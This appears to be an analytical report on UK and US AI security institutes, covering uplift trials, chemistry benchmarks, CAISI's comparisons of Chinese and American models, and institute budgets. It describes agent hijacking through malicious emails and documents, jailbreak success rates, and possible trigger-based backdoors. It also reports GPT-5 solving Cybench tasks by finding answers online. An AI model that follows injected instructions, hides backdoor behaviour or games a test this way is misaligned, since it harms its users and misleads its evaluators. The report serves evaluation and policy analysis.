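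At most, the trial shows that models available in summer 2025 probably gave novices a modest advantage but did not make them competent virologists. To find out whether this was still true in late 2026, a government would have to run a new trial with newer models and enough participants to allow for low completion rates.

### DualChem and the American guidance

The published evidence on chemistry is weaker because none of the trials described above involved chemical weapons or anything close to them. The American institute's main public contribution is DualChem, a benchmark it developed with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI systems. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes it as 600 questions on subjects such as designing and synthesising molecules. Experts wrote questions whose answers could serve legitimate or harmful purposes, instead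 of openly dangerous requests that a model would probably refuse.

Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They got about half the answers right, and the best got about 67%. The models' assessments of how sensitive a question was often differed from the experts', and in most cases the models answered even when they had identified that the information could be misused. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, told FedScoop that she had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

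Sehwag also said that the team wanted to know how much uplift a novice could get from a model. DualChem does not measure that, because it scores only the models' answers. The American institute had noted this limit in January 2026, in a draft guide to automated benchmarks. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark* (Smith, 2026) reported that, according to the draft, such benchmarks work less well for evaluations that involve people. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices for valid and reproducible tests as "only beginning to emerge".

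Still later, on 24 November 2026, the institute, by then renamed CAISSI, asked for comments on a first draft of guidance for measuring uplift. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the comment period, which was to run until 22 February.

Such guidance matters because small choices in a study can change its result. Hong and colleagues had to decide who counts as a novice, what the comparison group may use, whether to leave the models' safeguards on, how much time to give participants, and whether to count finished work or partial progress. AI would have looked more helpful than it did on the main measure if they had reported only intermediate steps, and it might have looked less helpful if they had left the safety classifiers on. Without agreed rules, a government can hardly compare the uplift from different models or decide how much is too much.

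### Whether the risk was demonstrable in June 2025

If "demonstrable risks", in the stricter sense, means harm that has already happened, the public evidence did not support Howard Lutnick's statement of 3 June 2025. None of the research described here documents an attack in which AI helped anyone make a biological or chemical weapon.

Lutnick was partly right on the looser reading, which requires only a laboratory demonstration. Models had been beating PhD-level experts on UK AISI's biology questions for more than a year and had been writing feasible protocols since late 2024, although the institute did not publish these results until that December. Anthropic had also reported that Opus 4 improved novices' plans. These findings demonstrate a capability, but it was still unknown whether that capability would help a novice in a real laboratory. Hong and colleagues began their trial 23 days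 after Lutnick's statement. Their results, published the following February, showed that AI probably helped a little, with a real possibility that it did not help at all.

The evidence on chemical weapons was weaker than the evidence on biological ones. US AISI announced its partnership with Scale in February 2025 and chose chemistry as the subject, but Scale published the resulting test, DualChem, only after the institute had become CAISSI in 2026. Lutnick therefore called the risk demonstrable before his department had the test it commissioned to measure it.

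Lutnick still had a good reason to keep testing for these weapons. A biological attack could be so severe that a government should not wait for one to prove the danger, and the experts' failure to predict the trial's results shows how uncertain the risk is. But this argument relies on the severity of the harm and uncertainty about its likelihood, as did Rishi Sunak's 2023 argument for preparing against loss of control.

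## American tests of Chinese models

Tests of weapons knowledge and hacking skill measure what a model could do for an attacker. Lutnick also told CAISI to look for dangers that rivals' models pose to the people who use them. Most of the evidence on these dangers comes from giving Chinese and American models the same tasks, and the results depend heavily on which models and tasks the testers choose.

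### The House committee's case against DeepSeek

Congress made the case before CAISI existed. On 16 April 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), which investigates the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), published a report on DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model had surprised the American industry that January. The committee called DeepSeek "a profound threat to our nation's security" and listed four findings:

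- DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a company that the US government has designated a Chinese military company;
- it covertly changes its answers to fit CCP propaganda, as Chinese law requires;
- it very probably built its model through unlawful distillation, which means training a model on the output of another, in this case leading American ones;
- its model appears to run on Nvidia chips, reportedly including tens of thousands that the United States restricts from export to China.

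These findings rest on different kinds of evidence. Engineers can trace where an app sends its data, and anyone can ask a chatbot about Chinese politics and record the answers. The committee inferred the distillation and hedged its claim about chips with "appears" and "reportedly". It also drew on research by Graphika, a social media analysis company, which found that accounts affiliated with China had promoted the model at its release. On the size of the American lead, it quoted an unnamed American AI executive, who dismissed claims of 18 months and said the lead was "closer to three months". Nobody outside the committee can check how the executive reached that figure.

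Distillation and smuggled chips would help explain how DeepSeek caught up, and they support the committee's call for stricter export controls, but they don't show that using the model is dangerous. The finding about data shows a danger only for people who use DeepSeek's own app or online service. Companies can run the open-weight models on their own computers without sending DeepSeek any data. None of the four findings compares DeepSeek's abilities or security with those of an American model.

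### The evaluation of September 2025

CAISI made that comparison five months later, as the Action Plan had asked. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published on 30 September 2025, compares three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528 and the newer V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and open-weight gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, some public and some it had built privately with universities and other federal agencies. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reported that CAISI ran the published weights itself. The results therefore describe DeepSeek's models, not its app, which the House committee's finding about data concerned.

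CAISI concluded that DeepSeek lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption. It said the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The scores below are percentages of tasks solved. They come from a release CAISI published that December on another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, which is in the last column.

| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
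|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (cyber) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 50.5 |
| Cybench (cyber) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
| MMMLU (knowledge) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 | 83.2 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 93.1 |
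| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 84.3 |

DeepSeek was furthest behind in hacking. GPT-5 solved 73.5% of the Cybench tasks, and DeepSeek's V3.1 solved 40%. On MMLU-Pro, the best American model led by just over one percentage point.

GPT-5 accounts for much of the American lead. It beat DeepSeek's V3.1 on all eight benchmarks in the table, while Opus 4 beat V3.1 on only five. Among open-weight models, which anyone can download, V3.1 beat the American gpt-oss on six benchmarks and lost on two, both in cyber.

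GPT-5's Cybench score may have been inflated. CAISI later searched its test records for cheating, and NIST reported three cases in which GPT-5 had solved a Cybench task by finding the answer online, and none for R1 or R1-0528. Cybench has 40 tasks, so removing three successes would lower GPT-5's score by at most 7.5 points, and by less if it attempted each task several times. Its lead over V3.1 would still be at least 26 points.

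### Hijacking and jailbreaking

CAISI tested how well models resisted two kinds of attack, agent hijacking and jailbreaking. NIST defines agent hijacking as an attack in which someone puts malicious instructions into something an AI agent will read, such as an email or a website. The agent may then act for the attacker, for example by sending out its user's private data. In jailbreaking, the user is the attacker and words a request so that the model answers something it should refuse. Hijacking mostly endangers honest users, while jailbreaking endangers the people a dishonest user wants to harm.

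CAISI considered R1-0528 DeepSeek's most secure model, but agents built on it were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on American frontier models. In a simulated workplace, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

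As with AI's uplift in biology, the ratio means little without the baseline rate. Twelve times 0.5% is 6%, but 12 times 4% is 48%. A business might accept an agent that fails in 6% of deliberate attacks but could hardly use one that fails in nearly half of them.

The percentages behind some of the ratios are public. According to Ticong, agents using DeepSeek's R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for agents using American models, a ratio of about nine. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*, an unsigned summary on a trade website, reports that V3.1 produced phishing emails in 48% of attempted hijackings. The leading American model produced none, so that result has no ratio. These rates are high enough to support the security finding without the ratios.

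The figures for jailbreaking are harder to interpret. They matter to a company that builds a service for customers on DeepSeek's model and relies on the model to refuse bad requests, but they matter less when the attacker is a determined criminal, who can download an open-weight model and remove its refusals. CAISI's figure of 8% for the American models is for a technique already in common use, so it doesn't show that those models were safe from skilled attackers. UK AISI's experts had got past the safeguards of every system they tested.

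### "Four times as many" Chinese narratives

CAISI also asked the models 190 open questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review. It counted how often their answers repeated what it considered inaccurate or misleading CCP narratives. DeepSeek's models did so four times as often as the American ones, according to NIST.

Here the underlying rates are low. Ticong reported that V3.1 agreed with such narratives in 5% of its English responses and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. The ratio therefore depends on the language:

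- in Chinese, 12% against 3% is four times as many, and against 2% it is six times as many;
- in English, 5% against 3% is about 1.7 times as many, and against 2% it is 2.5 times as many.

An American using V3.1 in English would see two or three more of these narratives per hundred answers on Chinese politics than one using an American model. The finding matters despite the low rates, because a state that wanted to influence opinion through a chatbot would need to slant its answers on only a few subjects. But the questions were about China, so the results don't show how the models answer questions on other subjects.

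The language gap was wider for Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025. CAISI found that the model's answers agreed with about 26% of CCP talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI had added questions by then, so these figures cannot be compared with those from September. The pattern suggests that developers shape these answers mainly for readers in China, where Chinese law applies, although a company can comply with censorship at home and still spread propaganda abroad.

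### The comparison of costs

CAISI found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's V3.1 to reach a similar level of performance on the 13 performance benchmarks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* identifies that model as GPT-5-mini. This was CAISI's most surprising finding, because DeepSeek was known for being cheap.

DeepSeek's list prices were low, but CAISI measured the cost of the whole job, including retries and the extra steps an agent takes, which is the right measure for a buyer. Its choice of GPT-5-mini for comparison is more debatable. CAISI wanted a model of similar ability and chose one of OpenAI's smaller models. Daily Security Review reported that CAISI explained this choice and acknowledged the limits of the comparison. CAISI therefore found that DeepSeek cost more than one well-chosen rival, while NIST claimed more broadly in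 a heading that DeepSeek models cost more than "comparable" American ones.

Seven months later, CAISI (2026) got the opposite result when it evaluated the new DeepSeek V4 Pro. The testers again compared it with a small OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 mini, after excluding American models that were much weaker on public benchmarks or much more expensive per token. DeepSeek was cheaper on five of the seven benchmarks they could compare, and ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

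Token prices alone would not have predicted this. A million new input tokens and a million output tokens together cost $5.22 with V4 Pro and $5.25 with GPT-5.4 mini. But agents reread the same text many times, and DeepSeek charged 1.45 cents per million tokens for text a model had already processed, against OpenAI's 7.5 cents. Cost also depends on how many tokens a model needs for each task. CAISI counted only tasks that both models solved, so its figures leave out the money users spend on failures.

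### What Lutnick made of the results

In NIST's announcement, Lutnick said the evaluation made clear that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and that DeepSeek's weakness showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted".

CAISI was more cautious, writing that the growing use of these models "may pose a risk" to developers, consumers and national security. Daily Security Review reported that the researchers called their findings preliminary and limited to the areas tested, and wanted later work to cover more uses of the models.

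Lutnick's claim that DeepSeek trailed far behind is fair for the hacking tests and the comparison with GPT-5, but not for the knowledge tests or the comparison with gpt-oss. His conclusion about "foreign AI" goes well beyond the evidence, because the only foreign models CAISI had tested came from one Chinese company. The hijacking results justify a warning about DeepSeek's models, but the danger came from how easily they obeyed an attacker's instructions, so an American model that was as easy to hijack would be as dangerous.

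Lutnick also used evidence for the competitiveness argument as though it supported the security argument. Scoring worse at mathematics or costing more makes a model a poor purchase, but not a threat. If anything, weakness makes a rival's model less alarming, and the American officials who most feared Chinese AI tended to stress how close it was to American AI. The House committee had quoted an executive who put the American lead at three months. Five months later, Lutnick cited a large lead as a reason for alarm.

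Supporters of a ban on DeepSeek welcomed the evaluation. Representative Darin LaHood told Axios that he hoped it would win votes from both parties for the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act. Divyansh Kaushik of the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies compared the Chinese models to "Huawei on steroids", referring to the Chinese telecoms company that the United States has treated as a security risk. Banning DeepSeek's app from government devices would make sense on the House committee's evidence alone. CAISI's evidence better supports a rule on which models federal agencies may use to run agents.

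### The critics and the missing backdoor

Eric Hartford, a developer who makes uncensored AI models, called CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek "a political hit piece disguised as science" in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. He mainly argued that CAISI had not shown any backdoor, spyware or data theft in DeepSeek's weights. He told readers to run a model on their own computers with a network monitor, which he said would show that it sends nothing out.

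Hartford was right that CAISI reported no backdoor, although looking for one was part of its mandate. He was also right to distinguish DeepSeek's online service from a downloaded copy. But his experiment does not refute the finding about hijacking. A model on a private computer can still follow instructions in a malicious email if its owner has connected it to an inbox, even if no one in China is involved.

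It also does not settle whether there is a backdoor, which would be a behaviour planted in the model's weights that appears only when someone uses the trigger. According to an article in War on the Rocks, a website on defence and foreign policy, a compromised model can pass leading safety benchmarks, and security teams find such backdoors extremely hard to detect if they do not know what to look for. The article also cites the security company Protect AI, which had identified over 352,000 suspicious files across 51,700 models on Hugging Face by April 2025. That is evidence of risk in downloading models generally, but not evidence about DeepSeek, and a suspicious file is a different problem from a behaviour hidden in the weights.

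CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, came closer to finding something of this kind. According to a policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025), a CrowdStrike study published on 20 November found that DeepSeek's models were more likely to write flawed code when the prompt contained references that Beijing considers politically sensitive, particularly to repressed minorities. FDD, a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on China, concluded that Chinese models follow the party line and also "act on it".

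Certain words make the model behave worse, which could mean that someone deliberately planted a backdoor, but the effect could also be accidental. Training a model to avoid certain subjects may disturb its behavior when those subjects appear in an unrelated task. The study gives officials a reason to investigate whether DeepSeek did this on purpose, but it does not settle the question.

Hartford also asked why CAISI had left out Meta's Llama, the French company Mistral's models and other open models, which he expected to have weak safeguards too. This objection has some force, because CAISI included only one open American model, gpt-oss, which isn't enough to tell whether DeepSeek's weakness was typical of open models. Hartford thought DeepSeek was easier to jailbreak because it had spent less on safety training. He also pointed out that CAISI had not tested American models for American bias.

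He wrongly said that CAISI had claimed DeepSeek cost more per token without explaining its method. CAISI had compared the cost of completing tasks and explained how it chose the models. He also said DeepSeek did "slightly worse" on certain benchmarks, which understates the gap on Cybench, where it scored 40% against 73.5%.

Some benchmarks were private, and Hartford objected that outsiders could not reproduce the results. This is a real drawback, but published questions can end up in the next model's training data, and that model may then score well because it has seen the answers. The evaluation of V4 Pro partly addressed both problems, as the next comparison shows. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025) criticized CAISI's results as already one model behind, because DeepSeek had released V3.2 the same week.

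### From test scores to a lag in months

On 1 May 2026, CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek's V4 Pro and estimated that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier. V4 Pro was about as good on CAISI's benchmarks as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was about eight months old. DeepSeek's own choice of benchmarks implied a smaller gap, with V4 Pro about as good as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

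CAISI took three precautions. It fixed its list of benchmarks in advance, so it could not drop those on which DeepSeek did well. It reproduced DeepSeek's own score on one public test, GPQA-Diamond, which makes a faulty set-up unlikely. It also included two tests whose questions had not leaked into training data: PortBench, which it had built itself, and a restricted set of reasoning puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation. V4 Pro scored 46% on the puzzles, against 79% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Since an outside organisation wrote the puzzles, CAISI could not have caused this gap by designing a test that favoured American models.

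Turning many scores into one number of months takes several steps. CAISI borrowed a method called item response theory from educational testing, where examiners use it to estimate how able each student is and how hard each question is. The models are the students and the tasks are the questions. If model *i* has ability *θᵢ* and task *j* has difficulty *δⱼ*, the chance that the model solves the task is

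*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θᵢ* − *δⱼ*)).

A model has a one-half chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty. CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties that best fit its results for 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It gave equal weight to each of five fields: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Unlike a simple average, the method estimates the difficulty of the tasks separately from the ability of the models, so CAISI can compare models that were given somewhat different tests.

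CAISI reports ability on a scale where 400 points mean ten times the odds of solving a task, so a model that is *D* points ahead has odds 10^(*D*/400) times as high. V4 Pro scored 800, GPT-5.4 mini 749, Opus 4.6 999 and GPT-5.5 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, the method predicts that:

- GPT-5.4 mini, 51 points behind, succeeds about 43% of the time;
- Opus 4.6, 199 points ahead, succeeds about 76% of the time;
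- GPT-5.5, 460 points ahead, succeeds about 93% of the time.

To estimate how far Chinese models lag behind American ones, CAISI plotted the scores of the leading publicly released models against their release dates and drew a trend line for each country. The lag is the horizontal distance between the lines, or how long ago the American line was at the Chinese line's current score. It equals the score gap divided by the American line's monthly gain, so a 400-point gap is a lag of eight months if the American line rises 50 points a month and four months if it rises 100.

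The lag in months and the difference in ability can therefore move in opposite directions. If American progress sped up while China stayed eight months behind, Chinese models would be further behind in ability than before. A government needs the lag in months to estimate how soon a rival will have a dangerous capability, and the difference in ability to judge how much better its own tools are.

The statistical error in the scores is fairly small. V4 Pro's score of 800 has a margin of 28 points either way, or about half a month of progress if the frontier gained 50 points a month. The choice of tasks affects the results far more. V4 Pro solved 97% of one set of mathematics problems, against 100% for GPT-5.5, but only 44% of PortBench, against 78%. A single ability score treats a model as equally able at everything, but V4 Pro was nearly level in mathematics and far behind in software and hacking.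 CAISI also estimated V4 Pro's main cyber score, 32%, from only some of the tasks. Giving cyber more weight would probably have made the estimated lag longer.

### GLM-5.2 and the case against generalising

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (8 July 2026) came out although in June the administration had stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. Z.ai, a Beijing company founded by researchers from Tsinghua University, had released GLM-5.2 on 16 June. CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at the time, about as good overall as GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, from February 2026. By those dates, GLM-5.2 trailed by about six months overall and four months in hacking, less than the eight months for V4 Pro. However, matching one model with another is a rougher method than comparing trend lines.

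GLM-5.2 was still far behind the best American models at the hardest hacking tasks. ExploitBench tests whether models can turn known flaws in the engine that runs code in Chrome into working attacks. GLM-5.2 captured 21.4% of the flags, against 38.1% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview. CAISI tested the American models with some of their safeguards turned off, so ordinary customers would get less help from them than CAISI did.

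The security results complicate the picture from 2025. CAISI hid 31 publicly available hijacking attacks in simulated emails, calendar entries and documents, and none of them worked on GLM-5.2. It then used an automated system that keeps inventing new attacks against a particular model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks longer than the other open-weight models did, but not as long as the closed American ones.

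The closed American models were still the most secure, as they had been in 2025. But the 2025 evaluation had presented the risk of hijacking as a feature of DeepSeek's models, and Lutnick had extended that claim to foreign AI in general. A second Chinese company did much better within a year. That fits Hartford's suggestion that weak security reflects how much a developer spends on it far better than it fits the idea that Chinese models are inherently easy to subvert.

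GLM-5.2's results on misuse were mixed. It refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when CAISI used public jailbreaks, which often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused in ten tests that asked it to build working attacks on software step by step and did not state a malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. CAISI scored those answers for compliance and detail but not accuracy, so the scores are weak evidence of whether GLM-5.2 would help anyone make a weapon.

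CAISI pointed out that such figures show only the least an attacker could get from an open-weight model, because anyone who runs the model can remove its refusals. This is true of every open-weight model, including gpt-oss, so the decision to publish the weights matters more than the nationality of the company that trained the model.

Neither CAISI's evaluation of V4 Pro nor its assessment of GLM-5.2 has a section on CCP narratives, although looking for them was one of CAISI's tasks under the Action Plan. CAISI's wording also changed. Lutnick's verdict appeared near the top of the 2025 announcement, whereas in 2026 the testers described GLM-5.2's results on safeguards and security as "mixed" and its ranking among open-weight models as probable.

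### How far ahead the United States is

Most other estimates of the American lead are shorter than CAISI's eight months. UK AISI has put the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has estimated about four. The estimates may differ because they measure different things. CAISI combined five fields, while UK AISI looked only at cyber tasks. Estimates also depend on whether they compare Chinese models with American ones or open-weight models with closed ones. These comparisons overlap because most leading Chinese models are open-weight and most leading American ones are closed.

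All these figures leave out unreleased models. CAISI's chart for V4 Pro includes only public models, so the American lead it measures excludes any powerful system that a US developer has withheld. Chinese companies may be withholding models too.

Chinese developers continue to claim that their models almost match American ones. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, noted in autumn 2026 that Moonshot's own benchmarks put its new Kimi K3.1 Pro about level with Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at half the price of Opus 5.5 (Willison 2026). The DeepSeek case suggests discounting Moonshot's claim until an independent tester has checked it, because the benchmarks DeepSeek chose made an eight-month lag look like two months.

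The Action Plan argues that American models give early warning of what adversaries will soon have. If CAISI finds a dangerous ability in an American model at release, a lag of four to eight months gives the government perhaps half a year to prepare before anyone can download a Chinese model with the same ability. The executive's figure of three months, which the House committee quoted, would leave even less time.

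### Who uses the Chinese models

The danger to users also depends on how many there are. NIST reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had grown by nearly 1,000% since January 2025, to nearly 11 times their earlier level. That growth started from a low base, because R1 came out that month, and it does not show how many people use the models. Ticong reported that V3.1 received 97.5 million queries in four weeks on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. That was about 25% more than the American open-weight model received in its first month, which works out to about 78 million for the American model.

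Kimi K2 Thinking, by contrast, had relatively few early downloads, although it led other Chinese models in tests. CAISI found that in the model's first month, Hugging Face users downloaded it only 10% as often as DeepSeek R1 and less than 5% as often as gpt-oss, an American model. These figures imply that gpt-oss had more than twice as many first-month downloads as R1.

Over a longer period, Chinese developers had a small lead. They accounted for 17.1% of downloads between August 2024 and August 2025, against 15.8% for American developers, according to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*, an article on Stanford University research. The lead was much larger among derivative models, which other people make by further training a published model for their own purposes. In September 2025, 63% of new derivatives on Hugging Face started from a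 Chinese model. In *Two Loops*, written for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, Luong (2026) counted over 100,000 derivatives of the Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba, the most of any model family on the site.

Derivatives matter for security because they may inherit flaws from the original model, such as a backdoor or poor resistance to hijacking. A company using a derivative may not know that the original model is Chinese. But further training can change a model's behaviour, and many derivatives are experiments that hardly anybody uses.

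*Beyond DeepSeek*, a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), explains why nobody has better numbers. People can run an open model on any computer powerful enough, so no central source records who is using it. One company may download a model once and serve millions of customers, while a developer's automated software may download the same model every day. Download counts therefore can't show how many organisations run Chinese models as agents with access to email, files or passwords, which a government would need to know to estimate how many people are exposed to the hijacking risk that CAISI measured.

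## The economic argument and the institutes' budgets

When a company builds its product on a Chinese model, American developers lose a possible customer, so the spread of those models matters to the US economy as well as to its security. Both governments said in 2025 that their institutes would bring economic benefits, but neither set out its reasoning in full. The British argument, pieced together from ministers' statements, has four steps:

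1. UK AISI tests models and helps developers fix the problems it finds.
2. People become more confident in AI.
3. Firms and public services use it more.
4. The economy grows.

The American argument depends on technical standards, which are agreed ways of building or measuring something:

1. CAISI tests models and learns how to measure them well.
2. Its methods become standards.
3. Companies and governments abroad adopt those standards.
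4. American companies dominate the market.

If one step has no effect, the institute's work adds nothing to growth by that route. But small effects at each step can still justify the cost. Suppose testing makes an extra 2% of British firms willing to use AI, half of those firms adopt it, and it raises their output by 1%. If the firms are of average size, national output rises by 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.01%. In an economy of about £3 trillion a year, that is £300 million, five times the £60 million a year that the government plans to spend on UK AISI.

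These percentages are invented, because ministers published none of their own. They show why a finance ministry might accept thin evidence for such a cheap institute, and why nobody could check the result afterwards, since a change of 0.01% is far too small to find in national statistics.

### Confidence and growth in Britain

Peter Kyle promised in February 2025 that the renamed institute would raise public confidence in AI and so help the economy grow. HM Treasury made a similar argument in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, published on 24 October 2026, writing that its spending on AI security "gives investors and innovators confidence to build here" and would help drive adoption. Neither Kyle nor the Treasury cited a survey or study to support any step of this argument.

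It isn't clear that testing makes people more confident. UK AISI does not certify models as safe, so it cannot reassure buyers the way a safety mark on an electrical appliance does. Some of its findings, such as those on safeguards, should worry buyers. Testing could still raise confidence if developers fixed problems before release and the public then saw fewer accidents. To show that, the government would have to estimate how many accidents testing had prevented, and it has published no such estimate.

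The next step in the argument, that confidence leads to wider use, would be easier to check, because a government could ask firms that don't use AI what is stopping them. If most blamed cost, a lack of skills or having no use for it, greater confidence would change little. If they said they distrusted AI, UK AISI's work might not address their reasons. A hospital may fear wrong answers and a recruiter biased ones, while the institute concentrates on dangers such as hacking and biological weapons. Kyle removed bias from the institute's work in the same announcement that promised greater confidence.

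Millions of people had taken up AI quickly without official assurance from an institute. Fist (2025), who directs emerging technology policy at the Institute for Progress, an American research organisation, told the House Science Committee that people had used DeepSeek's chatbot over 800 million times that March and ChatGPT 5 billion times. These figures aren't evidence of how a bank would choose software to handle its accounts, because trying a free chatbot takes little commitment.

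British industry wanted the institute to have more money. The trade body techUK, which represents British technology companies, called the institute's new funding a "welcome win" in *Budget Bytes* (2026) because it had asked the Treasury for more. It praised the institute's expertise and influence abroad but did not say that any member had adopted AI because of the tests.

While promising growth from AI, the government was also funding research on how much growth wider use of AI produces. The HM Treasury announcement included another £23 million over three years for an AI Economics Institute, which will study how AI affects productivity, growth, jobs and living standards.

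The Treasury did say that AI was helping National Health Service clinicians analyse over 210,000 chest X-rays a month, and that the average wait for a follow-up scan had fallen from 6.3 to 5.6 days. If AI shortened the wait, that is a real benefit. But Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) quotes the government's claim in the Budget that AI's opportunities "can only be realised if it is trusted and secure". Either the hospital systems were already trusted and secure, or AI can bring some benefits without meeting that standard.

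The government could have cited a general estimate of the return on its research spending. The science and technology department, which runs UK AISI, estimated that each pound of public research money brings £8 of net benefits in the long run (DSIT, 2025). At that rate, £240 million for the institute would produce about £1.9 billion. But the estimate is an average for all public research, much of which leads to new products and medicines. An institute that looks for dangers in other people's products may bring more or less than that, and probably in a different way.

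### Standards and dominance in the United States

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made the American economic argument at a House hearing in January 2026. He said good standards from CAISI and NIST would "empower the proliferation of this technology across many industries", according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. He wanted CAISI to concentrate on standards because that is what NIST does well. NIST's long experience of measurement makes it a sensible home for the work, but success in other fields doesn't show that AI testing is ready for standards. NIST said that same month that consistent practices for AI benchmarks were only beginning to appear.

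Foreign companies and governments would also have to adopt the American standards. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would direct NIST and the Energy Department to promote American AI standards abroad. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* quotes a summary that calls for "coalitions with like-minded governments" and excludes China. The article mentions no country that had already agreed to adopt the standards. The draft would also direct federal statisticians to add questions about AI use to their surveys, and the answers might eventually show whether standards encourage firms to adopt AI.

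Even if the world adopted American standards, American companies would not necessarily dominate the market. Any company, including a Chinese one, can meet a published standard. When CAISI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2, for instance, the model resisted hijacking better than other open-weight models. A standard gives American companies an advantage if they can meet it sooner or more cheaply than their rivals, or if it requires technology that they own.

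Fist attributed China's dominance in 5G mobile networks partly to Huawei's use of polar codes, a method of correcting errors in transmitted data. Their inventor, Erdal Arikan, earned his doctorate at MIT and then returned to Turkey. Fist used the example to argue that the United States should recruit more foreign scientists, but it also suggests that whoever develops a method may not control the market for it.

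Fist made a different economic argument, that customers around the world would be more likely to choose American models if they were more reliable than foreign ones. He also noted that large organisations take a long time to approve new software, so their first choice of open-source model could be hard to reverse. The argument is plausible, but he gave no evidence that customers chose models for their reliability. Developers were already building heavily on Chinese models in September 2025, when CAISI published DeepSeek's poor results on hijacking. Many may care more about a model's price, or about being able to alter it, than about how well it resists attack.

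### What the governments paid

The governments' budgets show how much the new arguments were worth in practice. The table lists the main sums for the two institutes.

| Funding | Amount | Period | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI's budget | £66 million | 2025/26 | Allocated |
| UK AISI's later budgets | £60 million a year, £240 million in all | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | Planned, may change |
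| Extra money for UK AISI | £120 million | Not stated | Announced October 2026 |
| Congress's funding for the American institute | $10 million a year | Fiscal years 2024 to 2026 | Provided |
| Technology Modernization Fund loan to CAISI | $10 million | Two years | Provided |
| House bill to put CAISI into law | $20 million a year | Not stated | Passed by committee |
| Draft Great American AI Act | $100 million a year | Fiscal years 2027 to 2029 | Draft |

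UK AISI's £240 million came from the Spending Review of June 2025, which set departments' budgets for several years. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that the money was part of £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's plan for growth through AI. Kyle had put "security" in the institute's name four months earlier, but the Treasury was still funding it as part of a growth programme.

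The new name did not immediately bring more money either. DSIT's plan, published in October 2025, gave UK AISI £66 million for that financial year and £60 million for each of the next four, a fall of 9% before inflation, although the department's total research budget was to rise over the same period. In a footnote, DSIT said the institute's funding was meant to "maintain current operations". This fits Kyle's description of a "reset" less well than his claim that the work would not change. DSIT also planned to spend £558 million on the National Measurement System, which maintains the country's standards for units such as the kilogram, more than twice what it planned for UK AISI.

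Congress gave the American institute the same amount before and after it was renamed. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as it had in each of the previous two years. Transformer estimated CAISI's total 2026 funding at about $15 million, including half of the two-year loan. By its estimate, UK AISI had almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff.

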